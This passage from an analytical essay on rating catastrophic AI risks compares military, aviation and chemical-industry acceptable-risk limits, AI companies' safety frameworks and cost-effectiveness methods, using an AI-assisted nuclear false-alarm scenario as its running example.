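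A similar worry arises when an organisation considers what it could do by itself. If a small research group could cut the 0.45% likelihood by a thousandth, it would have about a one-in-220,000 chance of preventing the attack. With an average of 3 million deaths, that would still save 13.5 lives in expectation. People accept the same reasoning when they fasten a seat belt for a short drive. But an estimate that a project removes a thousandth of the risk is usually much less reliable than the estimate of the risk itself. A group that can't say how its work would prevent an attack has no good reason to believe it would reduce the risk by that much.

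### Inflated scores, harmful precautions and neglected harms

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that governments should take catastrophic risks seriously even when they are unlikely. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can be reasonable to guard against the worst outcome, provided the cost isn't too high. But he also warns against "probability neglect", the tendency to focus on how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is.

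Probability neglect could easily affect the score of the nuclear warning scenario, because a mushroom cloud is easy to picture. Martin attaches a story to each of his AI disasters so that readers have the same risk in mind. The stories help define the risks, but each added detail can make an event easier to imagine while making it less probable. If a story has five details and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has only a 33% chance. An assessor who has just read the story may still rate the scenario as more likely than they would have without it. One remedy is to have assessors estimate the likelihood from a plain definition before they read any story.

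An inflated score distorts the estimate more when other adjustments multiply it. The nuclear warning scenario starts with 4,500 expected deaths. Using the mean likelihood instead of the median raises this to about 12,000, and using an average toll of 3 million raises it to 36,000. Both adjustments are defensible. But if the assessor has also rated the likelihood one UK level too high because the scenario is vivid, the total becomes 180,000, and four-fifths of it comes from that error.

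Every other entry in the register should get the same treatment. For a common harm with good records, the 90% range might extend only a factor of two either side of the median, which would put the mean 9% above the median. The adjustments would still favour the nuclear scenario, but people could check the reasons.

Precaution can also cause the harm it aims to prevent. Suppose that an AI warning tool adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of a mistaken launch through its own errors, but removes 0.08 points by exposing the errors of older equipment. A precautionary ban would then raise the risk by 0.03 points, or 900 expected deaths if the average toll is 3 million. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows which effect is larger.) Sunstein objects to a blanket rule of precaution because there are often risks on both sides, so the rule forbids both acting and doing nothing. The heavy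 tail of possible death tolls doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies equally to the war the tool might prevent and the war it might cause.

Finally, attention to rare catastrophes may draw attention away from harms that are already happening. According to Grey and Segerie, the AI Incident Database documents more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm, and people disagree about how to divide attention between such harms and extreme ones. If errors by medical AI killed 1,000 people a year, they would cause 5,000 deaths over five years, compared with 13,500 expected deaths from the nuclear warning scenario at a likelihood of 0.45% and an average toll of 3 million. Although the nuclear scenario is the larger risk, a safety team that could prevent a fifth of the medical deaths would save 1,000 lives, whereas lowering the nuclear risk by a hundredth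 would save an expected 135. If both projects cost the same, the team should work on the medical errors first.

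## Rules that set the acceptable likelihood by the severity

Comparing the nuclear warning scenario with medical errors can show a safety team where to start, but it can't show whether either risk is low enough to accept. To decide that, engineers who design aircraft, weapons and chemical plants often judge how bad an accident would be and then look up the highest likelihood they may accept for an accident that bad. If they estimate a likelihood above that limit, they have to act on the risk, even if another risk is larger.

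### Limits for military equipment

The US military's safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, contains a matrix much like those in risk registers, but engineers use it to decide which risks they may accept. The standard dates from 2012, and Document Center's sales page for it, *MIL-STD-882*, lists a 2023 amendment as the current version. In the 2012 text, an accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. A "negligible" accident might injure someone, but not badly enough for them to miss a day of work.

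| Probability of the accident | Name of the level | Risk if catastrophic | Risk if negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | Frequent | High | Medium |
| 1–10% | Probable | High | Medium |
| 0.1–1% | Occasional | High | Low |
| 0.0001–0.1% | Remote | Serious | Low |
| Under 0.0001% (one in a million) | Improbable | Medium | Low |

The percentages come from an example in an appendix, and each programme must write its own definitions. The percentages also need a stated exposure, such as the life of one item, a number of flight hours or a number of years. Over a five-year exposure, a British 2 for likelihood (0.2–1%) is "Occasional", which makes the nuclear warning scenario a High risk. To count as Medium, the scenario would have to become at least 2,000 times less likely, and it could count as Low only if somebody removed the hazard altogether.

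A system with a High rating can still be allowed. Before a programme exposes people to the hazard, an official with the right authority has to accept the risk, and if the risk is High or Serious, a representative of the users also has to agree.

The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The best is to remove the hazard by choosing a different design, followed by design changes that make the accident less likely or less severe, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone when an accident could be catastrophic. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions relies mostly on procedures and training, so by this standard it would need support from something like a second sensor that doesn't depend on the AI tool.

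The standard covers only unintended harm, so it could apply to an AI tool that raises a false alarm but not to an intruder. Its top category starts at a single death and, like the top British level, has no upper limit. The boundaries are also partly arbitrary. A committee chose the probabilities, according to slides from a 2005 conference of the NDIA, an American defence-industry association. The figure of one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed impossible to reach.

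### One in a billion

Aircraft designers work to a much lower limit. In the European rules for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure may have an average probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour, according to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how to derive that number. The aim is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of the total:

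$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100}=10^{-9}$$

A register with likelihood limits would need the same step. If the limit were 0.2% for each entry, the five nuclear scenarios in the earlier example would all pass at 0.15% each, although their combined likelihood is about 0.75%.

Nobody can confirm one in a billion by waiting. A thousand airliners that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to complete a billion hours. Designers reach such a figure by making sure that several independent things must fail before the aircraft is lost. Say a control system fails once in 100,000 hours and its backup fails equally often, but nobody notices a broken backup until the next inspection. If inspections are $T$ hours apart, the chance per hour of losing both is roughly

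$$10^{-5}\times\frac{10^{-5}\,T}{2}$$

because a fault in the backup goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. Inspections every 20 hours give one in a billion, but inspections every 2,000 hours give one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule from the American aviation regulator, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of catastrophes from two such failures. Before then, the agency's regulations didn't stop it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden fault and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. A warning system with a backup radar that had quietly stopped working would have the same weakness.

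The United States also limits the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. Under the Pentagon's Walske criteria, which date from 1968, a weapon may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating over its lifetime in normal conditions such as storage and transport. In an accident such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. If the conventional explosive inside the weapon goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

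If each of about 3,700 American warheads only just met the limit for normal conditions, the chance that any of them would ever detonate that way would be under four in a million. At a likelihood of 2, the nuclear warning scenario is at least 500 times as probable over just five years. The Walske criteria don't cover a war that leaders start because of a false alarm, since the weapons would be working as intended.

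### When nobody can estimate the probability

Limits like these require an estimate of probability, and both aviation and military engineers make exceptions where that isn't possible. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives the example of equipment for evacuating an aircraft, such as emergency lighting. Evacuations can happen in too many ways for anyone to calculate the chance that a fault in the equipment would matter, so the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. For some brake failures, it limits the effect, so that a single failure can at most double the aircraft's stopping distance.

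*MIL-STD-882E* treats software similarly, on the grounds that engineers can't tell from past data how likely a single software function is to fail. How thoroughly they must examine the software depends on how severe an accident would be and how much control the software has. The table gives the minimum examination required for software that could contribute to a catastrophic accident.

| What the software does | What engineers must analyse, besides safety tests |
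|---|---|
| Controls equipment, with no safe way for anyone to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Shows information on which an operator must act immediately | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | Requirements, architecture and design |
| Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture |

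An AI tool that interprets warning data would probably belong in the third row as long as officers could check the satellites and radars separately. If the tool merged the data and replaced those checks, the reason for putting it in the third row would no longer hold, and engineers would have to analyse the code too. Analysing the code of a neural network might achieve little, because the network's behaviour depends mainly on numbers learned in training rather than on lines a programmer wrote.

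If the team doesn't complete the work for either of the top two rows, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The manager must then either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of a High risk. Missing evidence therefore counts against the system, whereas in an ordinary register a scenario can get a low likelihood because nobody has found evidence that it is likely.

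### Lower limits for larger accidents

A single limit for every catastrophe treats one death like a million. Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites can avoid this with an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency $F$ of accidents that kill at least $N$ people. Both axes usually go up in tens. A limit on such a graph is often a straight line with the formula

$$F(N)=\frac{C}{N^{a}}$$

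where $C$ sets the height of the line and $a$ its steepness.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. A line through that point with $a=1$ has $C=0.01$. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants is steeper, with $a=2$ and $C=0.001$. Neither government designed its limit for war, so the bottom row of the table is only an extrapolation.

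| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, line through the British point | Highest yearly frequency, Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million billion |

A likelihood of 0.2% over five years, the bottom of the British level 2, is about 0.04% a year. That is 40,000 times the gentler line's limit for a million deaths.

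With $a=1$, the limit allows accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people to cause as many deaths on average as those that kill between 100 and 1,000. With $a=2$, it allows the larger accidents to cause only a tenth as many deaths as the smaller ones. The steeper line therefore gives more weight to a death in a large accident than to a death in a small one. If one plant has a 1% yearly chance of killing 10 people and another has a 0.01% yearly chance of killing 100, both exceed the Dutch guideline by a factor of 1,000, although the first kills ten times as many people on average. A regulator who could afford to fix only one would save more lives by fixing the first.

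This is a good objection to steep limits for ordinary industrial accidents. It is weaker for a catastrophe that destroys the hospitals, food supplies and governments survivors depend on, because the harm then grows faster than the number of immediate deaths.

A risk of war that just met the British or Dutch limit at one million deaths would exceed it at 100 million, because larger wars don't become rarer quickly enough. The tail exponent, which describes how quickly they do, is also the slope of their F-N curve, and it is about 0.53 in Clauset's data. At that slope, wars that kill at least 100 million people would be about 11 times rarer than wars that kill at least one million. The British line requires them to be 100 times rarer, and the Dutch guideline requires 10,000 times.

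### British reviews of severe, unlikely risks

The UK's national register has no such line. In December 2021, a House of Lords committee on risk planning published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, which criticised the government for how it handled severe but unlikely dangers and for looking only two years ahead. Because nobody can predict every disaster, the committee wanted more preparation that would help in many emergencies. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment method for the government, advised basing decisions more on a risk's impact and the country's preparedness for it than on its uncertain likelihood.

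The government replied in 2022 that it was already revising its method. The next public register, in 2023, assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. The longer period alone can raise a likelihood score, since on the current bands a constant 0.05% chance per year scores 1 over two years but 2 over five. Later editions moved long-term dangers such as AI into a separate assessment of chronic risks.

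These changes make rare risks easier to see, but the register still doesn't specify how unlikely a risk with an impact of 5 must be to be acceptable. That is understandable for emergency planning, which covers events like pandemics that happen without a government's permission, whereas a government can refuse to allow an AI tool in a warning system.

### What the EU Code asks of AI companies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to an engineering rule. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk, set criteria for what they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if it meets them. Every signatory must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, among others.

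The criteria also need a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out everything it can do, and for safeguards that people get around. If better tools could double a model's success rate on a dangerous task, a company that considers 50% unacceptable should act when it measures 25% in tests.

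However, the Code doesn't contain a limit like one in a billion. Each company chooses its own criteria, which can be based on a model's capabilities and don't have to include a probability. A signatory could therefore describe a nuclear risk as "unlikely" and "high impact" but base its decision on a test of the model's knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues contrast the inconsistency between AI companies' criteria with aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

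### How AI companies treat nuclear risk

The companies publish their own rules in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework included nuclear weapons in its CBRN category, as did Anthropic's policy before the company rewrote it in February 2026. Under that earlier policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework made nuclear and radiological risk a research category, meaning the company would study the danger without setting capability thresholds like those it had for biological weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere, a smaller company, left nuclear risk out because it considered the research on its likelihood too immature.

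These CBRN rules mainly concern people who want to build or obtain a weapon, and the nuclear warning scenario involves no such person. Rules about cyberattacks could cover an intrusion into a command system. None of these categories clearly covers a warning tool that mistakes sunlight for a missile, because the danger comes from the tool's lack of capability in a particular military job. An organisation with this scenario in its register can't assume that a company's nuclear threshold covers it.

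Most companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. A company can test before release whether its model can plan a cyberattack. But the likelihood of a nuclear attack also depends on who obtains the model, how well guards protect nuclear material and what leaders do in a crisis, none of which the company controls. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability test can't measure risk by itself, because a model that is harmless when defences are strong might become dangerous if they fail.

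*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Several companies had defined a harm they wanted to prevent, but none had set a limit that combined severity with a probability.

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | Highest acceptable probability |
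|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain weapons and cyberattacks | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated |

The thresholds for safeguards were also vague. No company had committed to a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). OpenAI and Anthropic had both allowed themselves to judge their safeguards relative to competitors'. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, its own model would add little risk. That may be true of each new model, but if every company reasons this way, the total risk can keep rising without any company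 breaking its own rules.

The low scores should be treated with caution because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, not what they did, and the scoring involved judgement. The researchers, who did the assessment at SaferAI, took their benchmark from earlier work by a team that included three of them, so the scores partly measure how closely companies followed the researchers' own recommendations. The finding about missing probabilities is less open to this objection because anyone can check the documents for a number.

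California law may even discourage precise commitments, because the state can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company has much more room to argue that it kept a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than a promise to hold its jailbreak rate below 1%.

### A limit that nobody can check

One good reason to hesitate before demanding probabilities from AI companies is that very low probabilities are hard to check against the historical record. Suppose a government accepts at most a 0.01% chance of the nuclear warning scenario over five years. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was that low would take about 150,000 years without an attack, under unchanging conditions. The 81 years without an attack so far are only 1.2 times as likely if the risk is 0.01% as they are if it is 1%.

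An event chain could produce a figure of 0.01%, but the allowance for an unsound chain added 0.05%, five times the limit, even in the milder of the earlier examples. Such a limit can also make matters worse, because anyone who wants to deploy the tool has a reason to pick inputs that give 0.009%. If no method can tell 0.01% from 1%, whether the tool meets the limit depends mostly on how willing people are to write down a small number.

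The best reply is to set limits on things people can measure, as the FAA does with brakes and evacuation equipment. The five-step chain for a false alarm gave a total of 0.05%, with officers and other sensors failing to expose one error in ten. If they failed only 2% of the time, the total would be 0.01%. A government can test that 2% with simulated false alarms. If officers caught 149 in a row, it could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 2% of similar ones.

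The 0.01% still depends on the guess that leaders would launch on one in ten of the warnings that reach them. If they would launch on half, the total goes back to 0.05%. The drills are therefore good evidence that the risk has fallen by four fifths, but poor evidence of its current level. They may not even show the improvement if the officers know they are in a drill, or if a real crisis would leave them much less time.

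A limit on how often jailbreaks succeed has a similar gap. If a company made 299 varied jailbreak attempts and all of them failed, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% succeed. But an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also share what works and invent methods the company never tried. The limit would have to cover the number of attempts as well, for instance by requiring the company to detect and block a user after the first few.

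Even with measurable limits, somebody also has to decide how much total risk is acceptable. If ten developers each contributed a risk of 0.01%, the combined risk could still be close to 0.1%. Aviation regulators can start from a target for the whole aircraft and divide it among the possible failures, but no regulator has set a total risk limit for AI companies to share.

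## Deciding what work the rating justifies

A limit on acceptable risk can require an organisation to act, but somebody still has to choose what to do. The size of a risk is a poor guide to that choice, because a large risk may be harder to reduce than a small one.

In the earlier comparison, the nuclear warning scenario (A) has an expected loss of 4,500 deaths, and the smaller, more probable disaster (B) has an expected loss of 1,100. Suppose that £10 million would pay for either new equipment that cuts A's expected loss by 2% or a measure that cuts B's by 30%. The equipment would avert 90 expected deaths and the measure would avert 330, so the money should go to B, even though A's expected loss is about four times as large.

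Now suppose that somebody finds a cheaper way to take 2% off A, such as a better checklist for the officers who investigate alarms.

| Measure | Cost | Expected deaths averted | Averted per £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment for A | £10 million | 90 | 9 |
| Measure for B | £10 million | 330 | 33 |
| New checklist for A | £1 million | 90 | 90 |

The checklist is the best value of the three. An organisation with exactly £10 million can't afford both the checklist and the measure for B. But if it can spend the other £9 million on projects about as good as B's, it averts 387 expected deaths by starting with the checklist, compared with 330 for B alone. Work on A has gone from the worst use of the money to the best, even though neither scenario's scores have changed.

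In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) lists four things a manager needs to choose well: a clear definition of the risk, a way to measure it, how much each mitigation would reduce it, and how much each would cost. Severity and likelihood scores cover, at best, the first two.

The size of a risk still matters because it limits what any measure against it can achieve. Eliminating B would avert 1,100 expected deaths, while removing a quarter of A would avert 1,125. This justifies searching longer for good measures against A, even if the first few look expensive.

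Wall also points out that a matrix leaves out how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. He describes this with a curve from behavioural research, in which the pain of a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, roughly as the loss raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.8. At a power of 0.7, a million deaths feels about 25 times as bad as 10,000 deaths, although it is 100 times as many. This weighting makes A and B almost exactly equal. The curve may describe how officials react to the two scenarios, but it's a poor guide to what they should do, because the last hundred thousand people to die in a war have as much to lose as the first.

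### Why a ranked list doesn't produce the best set of measures

Organisations are often advised to spend a safety budget on the set of measures that does the most good. They are also advised to give each measure a priority and fund them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that the two approaches conflict when the effects of different measures are uncertain but correlated, which he says is common. He finds this problem in business risk matrices and in scoring systems for homeland security, environmental hazards and computer vulnerabilities.

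An even simpler weakness of ranking risks is that one measure can address several of them. In this example, a third scenario, C, has an expected loss of 1,000 deaths, and each measure below costs £10 million.

| Measure | Averted in A | Averted in B | Averted in C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment for A | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Measure for B | 0 | 330 | 0 | 330 |
| Measure for C | 0 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
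| Network monitoring that helps with all three | 45 | 220 | 150 | 415 |

The monitoring does the most good overall, but if the organisation picks the best measure for each risk in its register separately, it will never choose the monitoring, because it comes second for each one.

Ranking the measures by their totals solves that problem, but it doesn't account for cases where a measure's value depends on what else the organisation buys. *Cost vs Risk in Defense Portfolios* gives a household example. People listing the ten things they most want to buy may include a house but probably not fire insurance, although they will need the insurance if they buy the house.

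The same thing can happen with a nuclear alarm. Suppose a new radar would let officers identify more false warnings, but the check takes eight minutes and leaders have only six. A second project would give leaders four more minutes. Each project costs £10 million and averts 20 expected deaths by itself, but together they avert 800. With £10 million, the organisation should buy the monitoring. With £20 million, it should buy the radar and the extra time, because the best pair that includes the monitoring averts only about 680. The best choice for the smaller budget is therefore not part of the best choice for the larger one, so no single ranked list can be right for both.

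Correlation matters most when several measures guard against the same event. Suppose an organisation adds two barriers against A, each with a 50% chance of working in a real crisis. If both depend on officers trusting the same screen, they will work or fail together, and 2,250 of the 4,500 expected deaths remain. If they fail independently, only 1,125 remain. Scoring each barrier separately would give the same scores in both cases.

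Cox's remedy is to compare whole combinations of measures, as investors do with portfolios. The six measures in these examples allow only 64 combinations, few enough for a spreadsheet. But according to *Optimal allocation of limited resources among discrete risk-reduction options*, a standard version of the method can waste money on insignificant improvements because it treats unspent money like empty space, as having no value. The organisation could use that money elsewhere. The inputs are also guesses, and the combination that looks best is likely to include some of the most exaggerated ones. If two combinations are within 10% or 20% of each other, the organisation should treat them as tied and choose for other reasons.

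### When to find out more before acting

Sometimes research is the best use of money. The value of information is how much answering a question first is expected to improve a decision, and it can be calculated in simple cases.

Suppose a measure would remove 10% of the risk of an attack that kills one million people. The same money could prevent 500 expected deaths elsewhere, so the measure has to prevent at least 500 to be worth its cost. The assessor gives an 80% chance that the likelihood of the attack is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 2%.

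| True likelihood | Assessor's confidence | Expected deaths averted | Compared with the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 100 | 400 fewer |
| 2% | 20% | 2,000 | 1,500 more |

On average the measure averts

$$0.8\times100+0.2\times2{,}000=480$$

expected deaths, so the organisation shouldn't buy it now. But if it could learn the true likelihood first, it would buy the measure only in the 2% case and spend the money elsewhere in the other. The expected gain is

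$$0.8\times0+0.2\times(2{,}000-500)=300$$

Learning the answer is therefore worth up to 300 expected deaths averted. The money needed for the measure could avert 500 deaths elsewhere, so the organisation could spend up to three-fifths of that amount on finding out.

A real study is worth less than a perfect one because it can be wrong. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever likelihood is true, its value falls from 300 to 176. At 60%, its value is 52. Delay also reduces the value. If a perfect study takes one of the five years and the measure costs the same afterwards, the measure can avert only 1,600 deaths in the 2% case, and the study's value falls from 300 to 220.

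No study could measure the likelihood of a nuclear attack directly, and the decades without one are only weak evidence of whether it is 0.1% or 2%. But an assessor's uncertainty may depend on a smaller question that somebody can answer. For example, the assessor may think that the likelihood is 2% if an AI tool has replaced the officers' separate checks of the satellites and radars, and 0.1% if it hasn't. A government can find out which is true of its own warning system in a few days. Finding out about a rival's system is much harder, so that study may not be worth doing.

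Research has no value if every plausible answer leads to the same decision. If the measure cost only as much as averting 80 deaths elsewhere, it would be worth buying at both likelihoods, and the organisation could skip the study.

### Measures that work across a wide range of likelihoods

When nobody can settle how likely catastrophic misuse is, cheap measures that help in many situations become more attractive. The Federation of American Scientists ended its account of the February roundtable with a list of "no-regrets steps", including clearer bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and more capacity for the government to test the systems it does use. These recommendations are based on expert opinion rather than measured effects. The evidence for particular safeguards varies, and each of them could backfire.

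Giving leaders more time to decide has the clearest quantitative support. In Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, about 1% of alarms remain unexplained if leaders have 16 minutes to decide and a check takes 3.5 minutes on average. Four more minutes would lower this to about 0.33%. This reduction of roughly two-thirds doesn't depend on how many false alarms occur or how readily leaders would launch, so an organisation can value the extra time without settling either question. It does depend on the model's assumption about how long difficult checks take, and they may take much longer.

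An AI tool could produce the same benefit by making checks a fifth faster, so that they averaged 2.8 minutes. But if leaders then decided a fifth sooner, the benefit would disappear. A longer procedure has its own danger, because a government might fear that an attack would destroy its leaders before they could respond. Long notes that the United States has at times responded to this fear by delegating authority to lower commanders. Delegation would increase the number of people who could launch by mistake.

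Independent sensors exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which is better evidence that they work than most safeguards have. Their value depends on how their reports are combined. Suppose two sensors make independent errors, and each falsely reports an attack on 1% of days and misses 1% of real attacks.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Days with a false alarm | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
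| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Both sensors must report an attack | 0.01% | 2% |
| Either sensor is enough | 2% | 0.01% |

A government that adds a second sensor and responds to a report from either one doubles its false alarms. The stricter rule, which requires reports from both, works well only if the sensors have little in common. If a shared fault, such as an error in an AI tool that processes both sensors' data, causes both to report falsely on 0.1% of days, the stricter rule gives about eleven times as many false alarms as the table shows.

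There is less evidence about crisis communications, because the years since 1945 would look much the same whether hotlines had prevented a war or made no difference. The argument for them is that they let a leader ask a rival about a suspicious launch, regardless of whether the warning came from an AI tool, a faulty chip or a hacker. The Federation of American Scientists mentions CATALINK, a concept for more resilient communications, as a possible model. However, an attacker could send false messages through a channel that leaders trust, and a leader who gets no reply might take the silence as guilt. Regular test calls and a way to verify the sender would reduce both dangers.

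Reviews of failures and near misses cost little, and the historical cases suggest they would be useful. Concorde's tyres burst many times before a burst tyre brought down an aircraft, and the fault behind the American false alarm of 3 June 1980 recurred three days later. The Federation proposes that governments, AI developers and military operators report incidents to each other. Reviews also need to cover more than the software. In a background paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace attributes some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age to misperception, poor communication and organisational problems.

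Reviews can do harm if managers punish staff who report mistakes, because others will then hide mistakes. Published details can also help attackers. And better reporting raises the number of known incidents, so a system can look more dangerous while its operators are learning to make it safer.

Some safeguards apply to the AI tool itself. Participants described current models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They wanted tests of the whole team of people and AI, because testing the model alone can't show whether officers would catch its errors. The Federation also recommends that a tool introduced for a supporting task not move to a more sensitive one without a new review, new tests and new permission. This adds little work if the tool stays where it is. If the safeguard fails, it will probably be because the review has become a formality, especially when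 a military is under orders to adopt AI quickly.

### A model entry for the register

A register entry should show both the estimate and how good the evidence for it is. *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) proposes adding to a risk matrix a judgement of the strength of the knowledge behind the scores, a ranking of the assumptions they depend on, and attention to possible surprises. Assessors can judge strength of knowledge by asking whether the models predict well, the assumptions are reasonable, reliable data is plentiful, and experts agree.

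The nuclear warning scenario does badly on all four, so the evidence is weak, although this doesn't mean that the likelihood is low.

A range and a strength rating measure different things. Two assessors might both give a range of 0.045% to 4.5%, one after studying hundreds of comparable events and the other after a short meeting. The second assessor's range is much more likely to change with new information.

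The figures in the entry below are illustrative and come from the earlier examples.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An AI tool used in, or against, a nuclear-armed state's warning or command system contributes to a nuclear attack that kills over one million people and would not have happened without the tool |
| Period | Five years from the date of the rating |
| Severity | 5. At least one million deaths, and perhaps 3 million on average |
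| Likelihood | 2, which means 0.2–1%. The median estimate is 0.45% and the mean is 1.2% |
| Range | 0.045–4.5%, with 90% confidence |
| Strength of evidence | Weak: rough models, old data, untested assumptions and disagreement among specialists |
| Most important assumptions | Leaders would reject most false warnings that reach them. Officers can still check each sensor separately |
| Possible surprise | An AI agent disrupts a connected system that nobody had listed as part of the warning network |
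| Owner | The official in charge of the warning system, with a named adviser on AI |
| Measures | Unannounced drills, independent sensor checks, more decision time and incident reviews, each with its cost and expected effect |
| Next review | Within a year, or sooner if a trigger occurs |

The mean of 1.2% would score 3, so the entry gives it beside the 2 for use in spending decisions.

The owner needs the authority to change the system, which few organisations outside government have. A research group could own a study or a campaign, but it can't order a second radar. The adviser matters because policymakers often don't know what AI models can do, and AI developers often don't know how nuclear operations work. Case Lackner and Kara concluded that assessing the risk to civil nuclear sites requires both AI developers and nuclear security experts, and the same is probably true of warning systems.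 An owner whose career depends on deploying the tool shouldn't be the only judge of the score.

*The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* (Taarup, 2025) calls for more debate about how well strength ratings work in national reports that cover many risks. One danger is that someone treats "weak" as another ordinal score and multiplies it by the others. Another is that nearly every catastrophe is rated "weak", so the rating no longer distinguishes between them. The reasons given for a rating are more useful than the label, because they show what research might improve the estimate.

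### Events that should prompt a new rating

A yearly review is too slow if the warning system changes between reviews. The owner should write down in advance which events would require a new review of the rating and whether each would probably raise or lower it.

| Event | Likely effect on the likelihood |
|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed state uses AI to merge satellite and radar data into a single warning | Up, unless officers keep their separate checks |
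| A tool for finding documents starts to recommend actions | Up |
| Officers miss more simulated false alarms than the estimate assumed | Up |
| An AI agent breaks into a military network | Up, mainly for intrusions |
| A second, independent radar enters service | Down, if leaders wait for both sensors |
| A new model replaces the one that testers examined | Unknown until they repeat the tests |
| A year passes without a nuclear attack | Almost none |

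A good trigger is an event that could change a decision. In the research example, the assessor gave a 20% chance that the likelihood was 2%. Suppose that officers then do badly in a drill, and that such a result is four times as probable if the likelihood is 2% as it is if the likelihood is 0.1%. The chance that 2% is correct becomes

$$\frac{0.2\times4}{0.2\times4+0.8\times1}=50\%$$

The measure that was expected to avert 480 deaths would now be expected to avert 1,050, more than twice the number needed to justify its cost. The earlier decision was close enough that much weaker evidence would have changed it, because the measure is worth its cost once the chance that the 2% figure is correct exceeds about 21%.

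Agreeing on the factor of four before the drill makes it harder for people to explain away an unwelcome result. The owner should also decide in advance what good result would lower the score, or the score will only go up.

### How a biological or cyber entry would compare

An assessor comparing the nuclear warning scenario with an AI-assisted biological attack should use the same five years, threshold of one million deaths and requirement that the event would not have happened without AI for both. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks biological weapons as the most concerning of the dangerous technologies that AI could help create. Pathogens can spread from person to person, often undetected, so a single release could go on killing people far from where it began.

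An increase in the number of possible attackers could also raise the likelihood. Suppose that five groups could attempt such an attack and that each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.5%, a 2 on the UK bands. If AI increased the number of capable groups to fifty without improving their individual chances, that figure would rise to 4.9%, near the top of level 3. AI can't increase the number of nuclear-armed states so easily, and a terrorist group would still need fissile material to build a nuclear weapon.

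There is some evidence that AI could help with the biology. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which several AI systems outperformed human virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. A group would still have to produce and release a pathogen that spreads. An assessor should lower the estimate given good evidence that untrained people fail at the laboratory work even with AI, or that companies selling synthetic DNA reliably refuse dangerous orders. Easy access to capable models without safeguards would be a reason to raise it. 80,000 Hours thinks that terrorists are less likely than governments and large companies to control AI that can create new weapons, but warns that they might steal a model, get around its safeguards or use one that anybody can download.

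Surveys are of limited help in rating likelihood. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. The researchers who ran the survey acknowledged that respondents might have been concerned because the scenario was especially disastrous, especially likely, or both. An assessor therefore can't use the 73% to choose between a 2 and a 3 for likelihood.

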